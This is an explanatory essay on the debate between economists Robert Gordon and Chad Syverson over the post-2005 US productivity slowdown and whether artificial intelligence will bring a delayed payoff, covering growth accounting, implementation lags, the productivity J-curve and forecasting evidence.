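# Chad Syverson's Answer to Robert Gordon on Slow Growth and Artificial Intelligence

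## Gordon's case that fast growth is over

Robert Gordon and Chad Syverson are American economists who disagree about whether the slow productivity growth since about 2005 will last. Gordon, a macroeconomist at Northwestern University who wrote *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), argues that a group of inventions from the late nineteenth century drove a long period of fast growth, and that nothing since has matched them, nor will artificial intelligence. Syverson, who studies productivity at the University of Chicago, accepts that growth slowed. In a 2017 paper with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, he argued that past slow growth does not mean future growth will be slow, and that AI's benefits would come late.

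### Output per hour and what lies behind it

Most of the dispute concerns labor productivity, which is output per hour worked. If a bakery bakes 4 percent more bread this year than last and its staff work 1 percent more hours, its labor productivity has risen by about 3 percent. Some of that gain may come from extra ovens. To exclude their effect, economists use total factor productivity (TFP), whose growth is the part of output growth left over after accounting for growth in measured labor and capital. If the bakery's equipment also grew by 4 percent, and wages make up two thirds of its costs and equipment one third, then labor contributes two thirds of 1 percent to output growth and capital contributes one third of 4 percent. Together they account for 2 percent, and the remaining 2 percent is TFP growth. It may reflect better methods or management, but it also includes any measurement errors.

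Small differences in growth compound. An economy that produces $100 in an hour of work and improves by 1 percent a year will produce $128 an hour after 25 years. At 2 percent a year it will produce $164, which is 28 percent more than at 1 percent.

Gordon describes a fall in growth of more than one percentage point. In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, Gordon (2018) divided the century after 1920 at 1970 and 2006. He chose years with similar unemployment rates so that booms and recessions would not distort the comparison.

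| Average US growth, percent a year | 1920–70 | 1970–2006 | 2006–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.82 | 1.75 | 0.97 |
| Hours worked per person | −0.36 | 0.00 | −0.62 |
| Output per person | 2.46 | 1.75 | 0.35 |
| Total output (GDP) | 3.71 | 3.17 | 1.35 |

Over 25 years, output per hour doubles at the 1920–70 rate and rises by 27 percent at the 2006–16 rate. These figures cover the total economy, including government. Economists more often quote productivity for the business sector alone, so Gordon's numbers do not match those in most other work on the slowdown.

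### Inventions that could happen only once

Gordon (2012), in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, challenged the assumption, held by most economists since the 1950s, that growth would continue indefinitely. He pointed out that there was almost no growth before 1750. British income per person grew by roughly 0.2 percent a year between 1300 and 1700. He attributes the later growth to three industrial revolutions. The first brought steam engines, cotton spinning and railroads. The second, between 1870 and 1900, brought electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water with indoor plumbing, the telephone, motion pictures and much of modern chemistry. The third began with computers around 1960.

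Gordon calls the advances of the second industrial revolution and their offshoots the "great inventions," and he thinks they mattered far more than other advances. Electricity led to elevators, household appliances and air conditioning. The combustion engine led to trucks, suburbs, supermarkets and the interstate highways. These effects took about a hundred years to unfold, and in his account they kept productivity growing quickly until the early 1970s.

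Many of the changes had a natural end point. Until 1830 people and goods moved no faster than a horse or a sailing ship. By 1958 passengers were crossing the country at 550 miles an hour in a Boeing 707, and airliners have flown no faster since, because airlines want to save fuel. Rooms that had been freezing in winter and stifling in summer settled at about 72 degrees Fahrenheit all year. The United States went from 75 percent rural to 80 percent urban. In 1885 the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water, work that indoor taps later ended permanently.

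The reasoning applies to any one-off improvement. While families are leaving farms for more productive work in cities, output per hour rises each year. Once they have moved, output per hour stays at its new level, but the move no longer adds to growth. Gordon argues that by 1970 only second-round improvements remained, such as regional jets, ring roads around the suburbs, and central air conditioning in place of window units.

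This explains well why a particular boost fades, but it leaves open whether another set of changes, with end points of its own, could start a new one. On that question, Gordon relies on a judgement about how much newer inventions matter compared with older ones. He used to illustrate it by offering lecture audiences a choice. They could keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, but give up everything invented since. Or they could have every device of the following decade, including Facebook and the iPad, but go back to carrying water and using an outhouse. People laughed because the answer was obvious. The choice shows how much people would miss plumbing, but it is weaker evidence about productivity, because it compares a system that whole cities have come to depend on with ten years of gadgets, and because much of what a household gains from a tap never enters GDP.

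Gordon describes the pace of innovation as "frenetic" and doubts only its effect on output per hour. He does not claim that everything useful has been invented, a view the economic historian Joel Mokyr had ascribed to him. In 2012 he warned against that mistake, recalling that the telegraph company Western Union had dismissed the telephone in 1876, and he repeats the point in the 2018 paper in reply to Mokyr. The number of US patents issued rose by 27.9 percent between 2006 and 2016, faster than in the decade before, while productivity growth fell. Gordon explains this partly by arguing that important ideas now take more work to find. He cites research by Nicholas Bloom and others, which found that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density took 15 times as many researchers as in the 1970s.

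Mokyr had predicted that technology could change life in the foreseeable future as much as it had in the century and a half since the Civil War. Gordon took "foreseeable" to mean 50 years and calculated that fitting 150 years of progress into 50 would require productivity growth of about 6 percent a year, three times the average since 1865. That is an effective reply to Mokyr's sentence, but an optimist who hopes only for a return to the growth of 1920–70 needs less than half of that 6 percent.

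### Why the computer revival ended

US productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, which is the obvious objection to a story of steady decline. Output per hour grew by 1.50 percent a year in 1970–96, 2.38 percent in 1996–2006 and 0.93 percent in 2006–16. (The last figure is slightly below the 0.97 percent in the table because its endpoint is 2016 as a whole, not the final quarter.) Gordon credits computers and the internet with the revival. He thinks it was temporary because, like the earlier boom, it came from a change that could happen only once, in this case the switch to digital methods in offices.

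In Gordon's examples, secretaries stopped retyping drafts, spreadsheets replaced mechanical calculators, and libraries and auto parts departments threw out their card files and paper catalogs. By 2006, he says, businesses had largely finished this conversion to digital methods, and Google, Amazon and Wikipedia had already reached their present form. The smartphones and tablets that came afterwards were mainly for consumers. He also thinks the digital revolution was narrow. It changed office procedures in every industry but did much less for the physical work of manufacturing, construction, mining and transportation, or for education and health care.

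In 2012, Gordon calculated how much the computer revival, which he then dated to 1996–2004, had raised productivity. If productivity had kept to its slow 1972–96 trend, an hour of work in 2012 would have produced $49.60 of output in 2005 prices. It actually produced $53.90. On the fast trend of 1948–72, it would have produced $83.20. The revival had therefore closed about 13 percent of the gap between the two trends.

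Two points in Gordon's account leave his case open to challenge. First, he admits that economists do not understand well why the benefits came in a single decade in the United States, while western Europe and the richer economies of East Asia had no revival at all. It is hard to be confident that a boost will not recur without knowing why it came when it did. Second, companies began using computers around 1960, but productivity growth did not recover until 1996. Gordon accepts the usual explanation that computers were too small a part of the country's capital for a long time to affect the totals. By the same reasoning, a weak effect from AI in its early years would be poor evidence of its later effect.

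Gordon and the optimists disagree less about whether the slowdown is real. Some economists had suggested that it was an illusion because official statistics miss the value of new digital goods. Gordon answers that statisticians' methods have been fairly constant, apart from steady improvements. For mismeasurement to explain the record, those methods would have had to get worse after 1970, better after 1996 and worse again after 2006. He grants that free internet services have value to consumers that GDP leaves out, but the same was true of electric light and the washing machine.

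### The headwinds

Besides slower innovation, Gordon points to what he calls headwinds, forces that would hold back living standards even if innovation kept up its old pace. His 2012 paper lists six: demography, education, inequality, globalization, the cost of energy and environmental policy, and debt. He attaches a rough number to each in an "exercise in subtraction", but says the particular numbers do not matter. Of the six, only education directly affects output per hour.

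Workers with more schooling produce more, so productivity rises as a country sends a larger share of its children through high school and college. This source of growth ends when nearly everyone who is going to finish has finished. Average schooling in the United States rose from 7.6 years in 1915 to 12.5 in 1980, then only to 14.0 by 2016. Gordon cites estimates by Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, economists who study the history of education, that rising attainment added 0.41 percentage points a year to growth in 1960–80 and 0.26 points in 1980–2005. He expects education to add less in future because tuition has risen much faster than other prices and the extra pay that a degree brings has stopped growing. He also says education explains only a small part of the productivity slowdown.

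Demographic change affects income per person by changing how many hours people work. Growth in output per person equals growth in output per hour plus growth in hours worked per person. From the 1960s to about 1990, women moving into paid work raised hours per person. Now retiring baby boomers are lowering them. In 2006–16, output per hour grew annually by 0.97 percent and hours per person fell by 0.62 percent, so output per person grew by 0.35 percent. Aging explains only part of the fall in hours, and Gordon also points to men without college degrees who lost steady jobs and dropped out of the labor force.

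Inequality has also made the typical household's income grow more slowly than average income. Census figures that Gordon cites show average household income growing by 0.75 percent a year from 1970 to 2014, after inflation, and median income by only 0.28 percent. He thinks these data are flawed because they ignore taxes, most government benefits and the shrinking size of households. A broader study by Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman corrects for this and still finds that, after taxes and benefits, the income of the bottom 90 percent grew 0.33 percentage points a year more slowly than the average. Gordon compares gaps of this size with the 0.35 percent growth in output per person and concludes that the bottom 90 percent gained almost nothing from 2006 to 2016. This inference is rough, because the gap comes from a much longer period than the growth rate.

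US households owed 133 percent of their annual disposable income in 2007, and Gordon reasons that consumption must grow more slowly than production while they pay this down. Taxes to reduce government debt would similarly slow the growth of disposable income, though neither the repayments nor the taxes need slow GDP growth.

Gordon and Syverson disagree about productivity, but slower productivity growth explains only part of the decline in GDP growth that worries Gordon. GDP growth was 1.82 percentage points lower in 2006–16 than in 1970–2006. Slower productivity growth accounts for 0.78 points of that decline, and slower growth in hours worked accounts for the other 1.04. Even if Syverson is right about AI and output per hour, more than half of the decline would still need some other remedy.

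### Robots and artificial intelligence

Gordon calls the effect of robots and AI "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" because he thinks machines are replacing workers slowly and in a minority of industries. He reaches this view by going through the candidate technologies one at a time, looking about 25 years ahead.

Gordon thinks 3-D printing suits dental crowns and prototypes better than mass production on the scale of 17 million vehicles a year. Driverless vehicles could not yet handle snow-covered lane markings or unlit rural roads. He expects long-distance truck drivers to lose their jobs first, because drivers who deliver parcels or beer also unload the truck and carry the goods to the door, and someone would still have to do that if the truck drove itself.

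Robots had worked in car factories since 1961 and had spread to warehouses, but to little else. Gordon plays a game he calls "find the robot" and has found none in shops, restaurants, hotels, hospitals or building sites. He also quotes a newspaper account of a 2015 contest sponsored by the Pentagon's research agency, in which robots had to climb steps, turn a valve and use a power drill. The winning robot took 45 minutes to do what would have taken a person ten at most.

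Gordon's main point about AI is that it was already old. Customer service lines used voice recognition, Amazon recommended books, and software had displaced most travel agents, all without a visible jump in productivity. Computers were searching legal precedents and reading medical scans, though mostly alongside radiologists rather than in their place. In a McKinsey poll, leaders of major corporations put the gain from big data and advanced analytics at less than 1 percent of revenue or costs.

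This evidence varies in strength. A list of things machines could not do in 2015 or 2016 goes out of date as the machines improve, and the robot contest is the clearest example. The point about delivery drivers is stronger, because most jobs combine several tasks and automating one of them leaves the others for a worker to do. Gordon also notes that the US economy added 10.1 million jobs in the four years after two Oxford economists, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, predicted that 47 percent of American jobs would disappear within two decades. This job growth is evidence against mass unemployment, but it has little bearing on productivity, which can rise quickly while employment grows.

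Gordon does not cite the 2017 paper on AI by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson. The optimists he names are Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, for their 2014 book. He cites only one work by Syverson, an article on mismeasurement, for its estimates of what free internet services are worth to consumers. So he never addresses the argument that a long delay is normal for a technology like AI, although his own history of computers includes such a delay.

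Gordon's view had changed little by March 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT appeared. "It's not going to be a revolution," he said of AI in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*, a radio report prompted by his public bet with Brynjolfsson on productivity growth. He expected AI to raise productivity, but not the way electricity or computers had, and he compared recent technology unfavorably with the change from horses to trucks. He also said he would be glad to be wrong.

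Gordon's reasoning had shifted slightly, from industries that robots had not reached to tasks that AI could not do. Marketplace reported his doubts alongside Brynjolfsson's research on customer service agents, whose productivity rose by as much as 34 percent when they used a language model. Gordon replied that AI could automate too small a share of workplace tasks to affect the whole economy much. In a hypothetical case where AI raises output by 30 percent in work that makes up 5 percent of the economy, total output rises by 1.5 percent. If firms take ten years to adopt it, annual growth rises by only about 0.15 points. If the same gain covered 40 percent of the economy, annual growth would rise by about 1.2 points, enough to undo most of the decline since 1970.

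## Syverson's case that the payoff from AI comes late

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, the published version of their 2017 paper, start from two facts that seem to conflict. Machines were getting much better at work that had needed people. Software for labeling photographs had an error rate of over 30 percent in 2010 and 2.2 percent in 2017, compared with about 5 percent for people. Yet US labor productivity growth had fallen from 2.8 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3 percent in 2005–2016, and it had also slowed in 28 of 29 other countries with comparable data. These US figures, unlike Gordon's, cover only business outside farming. The economist Robert Solow had similarly remarked in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

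The paper considers four explanations. Optimism about the new technology may be unfounded, which the authors call false hopes. Official statistics may miss gains that people already enjoy. A few firms may be keeping the gains to themselves. Finally, the gains may be real but slow to arrive because of implementation lags. The authors think each may play some part, but they find lags the most convincing.

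### Mismeasurement and concentrated gains

Like Gordon, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors doubt that the uncounted value of free digital products explains the slowdown. Syverson had already tested the idea on his own in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2016). Working partly from data on hours that Gordon had shared with him, he calculated that US output in 2015 would have been $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person, if productivity growth had not slowed. If the slowdown were an illusion, Americans would have to be receiving about that much in uncounted benefits, but the largest estimate he could find of the value of internet services was less than a third of it. Productivity growth had not slowed more in countries where information technology made up more of the economy. Income data did not support the explanation either. Total income had exceeded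 measured spending since 2004, as it might if firms were paying workers to make free products, but the gap had opened in 1998, before the slowdown, and came from profits rather than wages.

In Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, an essay adapted from a 2017 lecture, Syverson added a calculation about the digital industries. Their output per hour rose by 80 percent between 2004 and 2015. If they had also produced the missing output, which he now put at $3 trillion, their output per hour would have risen by 415 percent. Like Gordon, he concluded that the slowdown "is real."

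The concentrated-gains explanation holds that a few firms capture the benefits of new technology, while they and their rivals waste resources fighting over those benefits. Two of the most profitable uses of AI in 2017, online ad targeting and automated trading, fit this description because one firm's gain is often another's loss. At an Atlanta Fed conference in May 2018, Syverson said he could believe such contests destroyed $30 billion a year, but he called $3 trillion "a really tall order."

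### False hopes

Syverson and his co-authors concede that hopes for new technologies have proved false before. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and for 60 years people had predicted that fusion power was 20 years away. Passenger jets no longer fly faster than sound. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation.

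They give two reasons for not accepting this explanation. First, their rough estimates for driverless vehicles and call centers suggested that a modest number of existing technologies could noticeably raise productivity growth. Second, knowledgeable investors and researchers were betting money and time on such gains. The second reason is weak, since one would expect investors to be excited even if the hopes were false. But they conclude only that it was too early to dismiss the optimism.

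They also write that the false hopes explanation would prove right if productivity growth "never escapes its current doldrums." This test has no deadline, and it assumes that AI's success would show up as faster growth. That need not happen if older sources of growth are fading. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, point out that the boost from earlier digital technology may be wearing off. Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, would then have to replace that boost just to keep growth where it was.

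The paper cites Gordon where it describes the slowdown, as an economist who regards the growth of 1995–2004 as a one-off and slow growth as the new normal. It does not cite him for the false hopes explanation, though he seems a natural proponent of it. That explanation is about particular new technologies, while Gordon's claim is about the whole economy and rests on a comparison with the great inventions. He could be right even if AI did everything its developers promised, as long as this added up to less than electricity and the combustion engine did. If some other invention revived growth, he could also be wrong even though AI disappointed.

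Gordon's view of AI is close to the false hopes explanation. The paper's description of false hopes allows for notable effects in some sectors and a small effect overall, which is roughly what Gordon expects. In his Atlanta talk, Syverson described false hopes as a "new normal of slow productivity growth," which is closer still to Gordon's view. If AI caused a large and lasting rise in national productivity growth, that would count against both views.

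### Why a large payoff could take decades

Under the lag explanation, the optimists can be right about AI even though measured productivity growth is slow. Productivity figures measure only what the economy has already produced, so they don't yet include the gains that investors think a technology may bring.

Syverson's argument begins with the claim that AI is a general purpose technology, which the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined as one that spreads across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam engines, for example, first pumped water out of coal mines and later drove factory machinery, ships and trains. Railroad schedules in turn created a need for standard time.

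Brynjolfsson and colleagues think AI could spread widely because so much work involves prediction. A driver predicts which way to turn the wheel, and a doctor predicts which disease explains the symptoms. Machine learning systems improve as they receive more examples. Better machine vision also makes other inventions practical, such as driverless cars and new factory robots. In 2017 this was mostly an argument about potential, and they called AI a "candidate" for the status of general purpose technology.

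More evidence was available by 2026. Baily and colleagues report that half of US workers had used AI at work by late 2025, though only 13 percent used it daily. A Census Bureau survey found that about 17 percent of firms were using AI in March 2026. A McKinsey survey had put the share at 88 percent a few months earlier, but its sample leaned heavily toward large corporations. The technology was still getting better and cheaper, and it had led to new products such as software agents that write and test code. Baily and colleagues call the evidence that generative AI is a general purpose technology "suggestive." Syverson's argument depends heavily on firms reorganizing enough to make full use of it, which they consider an open question.

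Even a very useful technology cannot affect national figures until there is enough of it. Computers reached their long-run share of business equipment, about 5 percent, in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. Ten years earlier, their share had been half as large. Gordon accepts this explanation for the slow start of computers. In 2018 Syverson said that the stock of AI was still too small to "move the needle."

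Firms must also invent and install whatever else the new technology requires, which usually takes longer than buying the equipment. At least half of American factories still had no electric power in 1919, about 30 years after the shift to alternating current began. The first factories to adopt electricity did so mainly to drive their existing machines more cheaply. The larger gains came when managers gave each machine its own motor, which let them place machines wherever the work required and made assembly lines practical. This layout seems obvious now, but it took up to 30 years to become common. Syverson and his coauthors blame the delay on what they call the "curse of knowledge", meaning that established firms were so good at the old way of working that they could not see or absorb the new one.

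The gains from computers also came late inside firms. In a 2003 study, Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt compared firms' computer spending with their productivity over periods of different lengths. The gains were small over one year and grew over longer periods, peaking after about seven years. They attributed the delay to changes in business processes. Firms that install large planning systems almost always spend several times as much on redesigning work and training staff as on the hardware and software.

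Online retail grew more slowly than its early publicity suggested. In 1999, when people already expected it to transform shopping, it accounted for 0.2 percent of US retail sales. Nearly two decades later it was approaching 10 percent. Retailers first had to build a distribution network, and customers had to learn new habits. In earlier work, Syverson and Ali Hortaçsu had found that the biggest change in retail in the meantime was the spread of warehouse stores and supercenters.

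These cases show that a large payoff can follow decades of weak results, but not how often it does, because the authors chose technologies that succeeded. Fusion power has also had a long delay, and it still does not supply commercial electricity.

### The productivity J-curve

Investment in a new technology can also make productivity look lower than it is. Syverson and his coauthors cite an estimate that companies invested $80 billion in driverless vehicles between 2014 and 2017, when hardly anyone was using them. The engineers' hours counted as labor, but much of what they produced was knowledge that GDP did not count. If all the money had been spent on labor, it would have lowered measured labor productivity by about 0.1 percent a year.

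Driverless-car designs are an example of intangible capital, meaning lasting business assets without physical form. Redesigned processes, training and data are others. While firms are building these assets, statisticians miss some of their output, so measured productivity growth is too low. Once the assets are in use, they help to produce goods that statisticians do count. Because the statistics do not include the assets among the inputs, they credit the extra output to TFP, and measured growth becomes too high. The authors call this pattern a J-curve and express the error as a formula:

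Measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (r₂K₂/Y)·gK₂ − (zI₂/Y)·gI₂

- K₂ is the stock of unmeasured intangible capital, and gK₂ is its growth rate.
- r₂ is the rental price of that capital, or what it would cost to use one unit for a year.
- I₂ is new investment in it during the year, and gI₂ is the growth rate of that investment.
- z is the price of one unit of new investment.
- Y is measured output.

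The first term is the error from leaving out an input, which makes TFP growth look too high, and the second is the error from leaving out an output, which makes it look too low.

A made-up economy in the paper's appendix shows how the balance between the two terms changes. In this example, r₂ is 0.12 and z is 0.3. In year 2, the stock of intangible capital rises from 25 to 105, or by 320 percent, investment rises from 15 to 80, or by 433 percent, and output is 11,025. The first term is therefore 0.12 × 105 ÷ 11,025 × 320 percent, or 0.37 percent, and the second is 0.3 × 80 ÷ 11,025 × 433 percent, or 0.94 percent. By year 7, the stock is large but growing slowly, and investment has started to fall.

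| | Year 2 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured output (Y) | 11,025 | 14,071 |
| Intangible capital (K₂) | 105 | 1,095 |
| Growth of intangible capital | 320% | 14.7% |
| New investment (I₂) | 80 | 140 |
| Growth of investment | 433% | −36.4% |
| First term, percentage points | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Second term, percentage points | 0.94 | −0.11 |
| Measured minus true TFP growth | −0.58 | +0.25 |

The bottom row uses unrounded figures. Statisticians in this economy would understate TFP growth by about 0.6 percentage points in year 2 and overstate it by about 0.25 points in year 7. The error disappears once investment and the capital stock stop growing. The authors chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the size of the error isn't an estimate of the real one.

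The J-curve doesn't explain the slowdown after 2004 either. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, a presentation of later work with the same co-authors, Syverson (2022) used stock market values to estimate the intangible capital accompanying older technologies. If investors value a dollar's worth of computers at far more than a dollar, the firm probably owns other assets that its accounts leave out. By 2016 the true level of TFP was 12.4 percent higher than the measured level because of software-related intangibles, and 3.7 percent higher because of hardware-related ones. But these errors had built up over decades, and correcting for them made the slowdown larger. AI could not have been responsible either, because investment in it before 2020 was probably too small to affect national figures.

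A technology's newness can explain why it has not yet raised productivity growth, but not why growth fell from 2.8 to 1.3 percent. In Atlanta, when asked what caused the drop, Syverson mentioned the lag and the "petering out" of the first wave of gains from information technology. Gordon says much the same about the computer revival, but he thinks that wave was the last large one, while Syverson thinks AI may bring another.

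### Could the lag argument be proved wrong?

Anyone who expects poor results now and good ones later can explain away a lot of disappointment. The 2017 paper makes this easier by proposing that the more far-reaching a technology is, the longer its full effect takes, so a bad decade could be read as a sign of AI's importance. The length of a normal delay also depends on where one starts counting. For computers, Syverson counts from the integrated circuit and gets about 25 years, while Baily and colleagues count from the advances of the 1940s and get about 50.

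Syverson gives no date for the payoff from AI. In his Chicago Booth essay, he says only that another wave of growth may come. In Atlanta he called the lag explanation a "best guess" and warned against treating it as "mechanistic." This is candid, but it means no single year's productivity figures could refute him.

*Will History Repeat Itself?* (Syverson, 2013) had already compared the slowdown with one during electrification that ended in faster growth, so Syverson did not invent the argument to excuse AI. Researchers can also test the argument before national growth recovers. If it is right, firms that adopt AI should be spending heavily on training and new processes, and their gains should increase with time. If productivity growth were still slow after most firms had used AI for many years and reorganized around it, lags would no longer be a good explanation. Syverson ran a similar test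 on the J-curve when he applied it to the slowdown, and he reported that it made the puzzle worse.

A more serious difficulty is that firms may never make the changes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues admit that companies attempting a transformation on this scale most commonly fail. They cite research showing that firms more than five years old add little to national productivity growth, because improvements at some offset declines at others. Progress therefore depends on new firms replacing old ones. Syverson (2018) noted in *AI and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, a set of slides for a Dallas Fed conference, that this turnover had been in long-term decline. If so, AI may take longer than the spread of electricity and computers suggests.

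The Harvard economist Rebecca Henderson (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox"*, agreed that the need to reorganize would hold AI back, but thought Syverson and his coauthors had underestimated the consequences. A senior executive had told her that his accounting firm planned to cut its hiring of college graduates by 75 percent within four to five years, largely because AI could do much of the auditing. Henderson argued that society would need time to provide education and other help for people who lost work or never got hired. Without that help, she warned, a public backlash could greatly slow the spread of AI.

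## Can past growth predict future growth?

Gordon has based several numerical forecasts for the US economy on past growth. Syverson and his co-authors argue that one decade's growth is almost useless for predicting the next decade's.

### Gordon's forecasts

In *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century* (2010), Gordon expected output per hour in the whole economy to grow by 1.7 percent a year between 2007 and 2027, and output per person by 1.5 percent. He had first presented the forecast, which drew on growth over the previous seven, 20 and 116 years, at a conference in October 2006. At that rate, American living standards would grow more slowly than in any other two decades since George Washington became president.

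In his 2012 paper, Gordon puts the same forecast for output per person at 1.4 percent. He starts from 1.8 percent, the growth rate of 1987–2007, and subtracts 0.2 points for retiring baby boomers and 0.2 for the end of the rise in schooling. He then switches from output to consumption per person among the bottom 99 percent of earners. For this group he subtracts another 0.5 points for rising inequality, 0.2 for globalization, 0.2 for energy taxes, and 0.3 for debt repayment with higher taxes, which leaves growth of 0.2 percent a year.

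Gordon admits that he chose the final figure, 0.2 percent, for "shock value," because it matches British growth between 1300 and 1700. He then found plausible subtractions that led to it, so it is not an estimate. His starting point is generous by his own standards, because the years 1987–2007 include most of the computer revival. He calls it a "heroic assumption" that another invention as productive as the internet is about to appear.

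Gordon gave lower figures in a 2014 paper, *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, and again in his 2016 book.

| Gordon's forecasts, percent a year | Period | Output per hour | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 paper | 2007–27 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 2012 paper | 2007–27 | not given | 1.4 |
| 2014 paper | 25 to 40 years after 2007 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 2016 book | 2015–40 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The 2014 paper also forecast growth of 0.4 percent in the income of the bottom 99 percent, or 0.2 percent after taxes and benefits. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors technology, objected in *Robert Gordon’s Cassandra World* (2014) that the paper had little to do with economic growth and was mostly about taxes, benefits and inequality. That fairly describes these two income forecasts, but the forecast for output per hour is only about growth.

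Between the 2010 paper and the 2016 book, Gordon cut his forecast for growth in output per hour by half a percentage point. Over roughly the same years, actual growth averaged just under 1 percent. By 2012, output per person was 8 percent below the path he had forecast in 2006, but he blamed the recession and the weak recovery and kept the forecast. He was right to lower his numbers later if slow growth tends to continue; otherwise, he gave too much weight to a bad decade.

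Other forecasters also lowered their expectations. In slides with data up to 2012, the economist Daniel Sichel compared several long-run forecasts of US productivity growth. They ranged from Gordon's 1.55 percent to 2.1 percent from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress. The CBO then cut its ten-year forecast from 1.8 percent in 2016 to 1.5 percent in 2017. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite this cut as a sign that official planners had become more pessimistic. Growing 0.3 percentage points more slowly each year makes the economy about 3 percent smaller after ten years, a loss they put at almost $600 billion in 2017 terms.

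Sichel reviewed Gordon's book in 2016, focusing on the future of technology. Gordon (2016) replied in *Comments on Daniel Sichel’s Review Article* that the book was "mainly about the past." His explanation of why growth was fast before 1970 could be correct even if his forecast for 2040 is too low.

### Does one decade predict the next?

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson tested whether past growth is a good guide. They took US productivity data from 1948 to 2016, calculated average growth over ten-year periods, and compared each average with that of the ten years before. They then fitted a straight line through the 50 pairs:

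Growth in the next ten years = 1.949 + 0.0857 × growth in the previous ten years

The number multiplying past growth would be 1 if growth always continued unchanged, and 0 if past growth had no predictive value. The estimate of 0.0857 is close to 0, and its standard error, which measures how far chance might have moved it, is 0.177. The line accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation between decades (an R² of 0.009). The results for TFP are similar, with an estimate of 0.136 and 2.3 percent of the variation accounted for.

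After a decade of growth at 1.3 percent a year, the formula gives 1.949 + 0.0857 × 1.3, or about 2.1 percent. After a decade at 2.8 percent, it gives about 2.2 percent, so the previous decade's growth barely changes the result. The authors concluded only that "historical stagnation does not justify forward-looking pessimism" and did not offer 2.1 percent as a forecast. Syverson also made the point on his own, in slides for the Innovation Growth Lab, a research network, where he listed it first among the reasons for believing that AI's payoff is merely late (Syverson 2018).

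The test is weaker than its 50 observations suggest because the ten-year periods overlap. The average for 1996–2005, for example, shares nine of its ten years with the average for 1997–2006. The record contains only six separate decades, which make five pairs. To account for the overlap, the authors recalculated the standard error. It rose to 0.278 when they assumed that errors could be related across ten years, and to 0.284 when they grouped the data by decade.

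As a rule of thumb, the true value should lie within two standard errors of the estimate, which means between about −0.5 and 0.65 if we use the largest standard error. At 0.65, a decade of 1.3 percent growth would probably be followed by one of roughly 1.5 percent, which is close to both the CBO's 2017 forecast and the Gordon forecast that Sichel reported. The data are therefore consistent with both a full recovery and a long continuation of the slowdown. Short records also tend to make growth look less persistent than it is, because with so few decades, any above the average must be offset by others below it.

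Productivity growth has also stayed at similar rates for long stretches between sudden changes. It averaged 2.7 percent from 1947 to 1973 and 1.5 percent from 1974 to 1994, before the computer revival lifted it to 2.8 percent. Predicting that the next ten years would resemble the last ten would have worked well in 1960 but failed in 1973, 1995 and 2004. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rightly say that no one could have predicted the turns in the 1970s and 1990s from productivity data alone. This is a reason to be unsure when a slow period will end, but not a reason to expect it to end soon.

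The formula's 2.1 percent is an extrapolation, because nearly all of it comes from the constant, 1.949, which reflects average growth since 1948. If the great inventions raised that average and cannot be repeated, as Gordon argues, growth need not return to it. The regression cannot show whether he is right, because its data start when those inventions were still spreading and it assumes a constant average.

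The two methods can give nearly the same forecast. In 2010 Gordon predicted growth of 2.05 percent in the private nonfarm business sector, almost exactly what the formula gives after the slowdown. That forecast is closer to the coverage of the 2017 paper than his figures for the whole economy are. The gap between his later forecasts and a return to average growth opened because he kept revising his numbers down.

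### Judging the technologies instead

Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose asking what existing technologies could do. Gordon does this too and is unimpressed. The 2017 paper gives two worked examples.

The first example is driverless vehicles. In 2016 about 3.5 million Americans in private industry drove trucks, taxis, buses and other vehicles for a living. Syverson and his coauthors suppose that 1.5 million could eventually do the same work. Private employers outside farming had 122 million workers, so they would need only 120 million for the same output. Output per worker would rise by 1.7 percent (122 ÷ 120 = 1.017).

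The second is call centers, which employed about 2.2 million people in 2015. Many callers ask the same few questions, and the authors thought software might handle 60 to 70 percent of calls. Cutting the workforce by 60 percent would raise productivity by about 1 percent. They spread each gain over ten years.

| | Workers before | Workers after | Productivity gain | Gain per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
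| Drivers | 3.5 million | 1.5 million | 1.7% | 0.17 points |
| Call centers | 2.2 million | 0.9 million | 1.1% | 0.11 points |
| Both together | 5.7 million | 2.4 million | 2.8% | 0.28 points |

Growth was 1.5 percentage points higher in 1995–2004 than in 2005–2016. The two examples together would close a little under a fifth of that gap. To close all of it in the same way within ten years, employers would have to produce their current output with about 17 million fewer workers, a cut of roughly one in seven.

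The authors regard the examples as a small part of what AI could do. They cite research by James Manyika and others, who examined 2,000 tasks and estimated that existing technology could automate about 45 percent of the activities that Americans are paid to perform. Manyika's team stressed that costs, regulation and public acceptance would determine how fast this happened. Another of the paper's examples is an impressive feat of engineering with a tiny economic effect. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, used machine learning to cut the energy used to cool a data center by 40 percent. American data centers spent about $2 billion a year on cooling, so the same saving in all of them would be worth about $800 million, or less than a hundredth of 1 percent of GDP.

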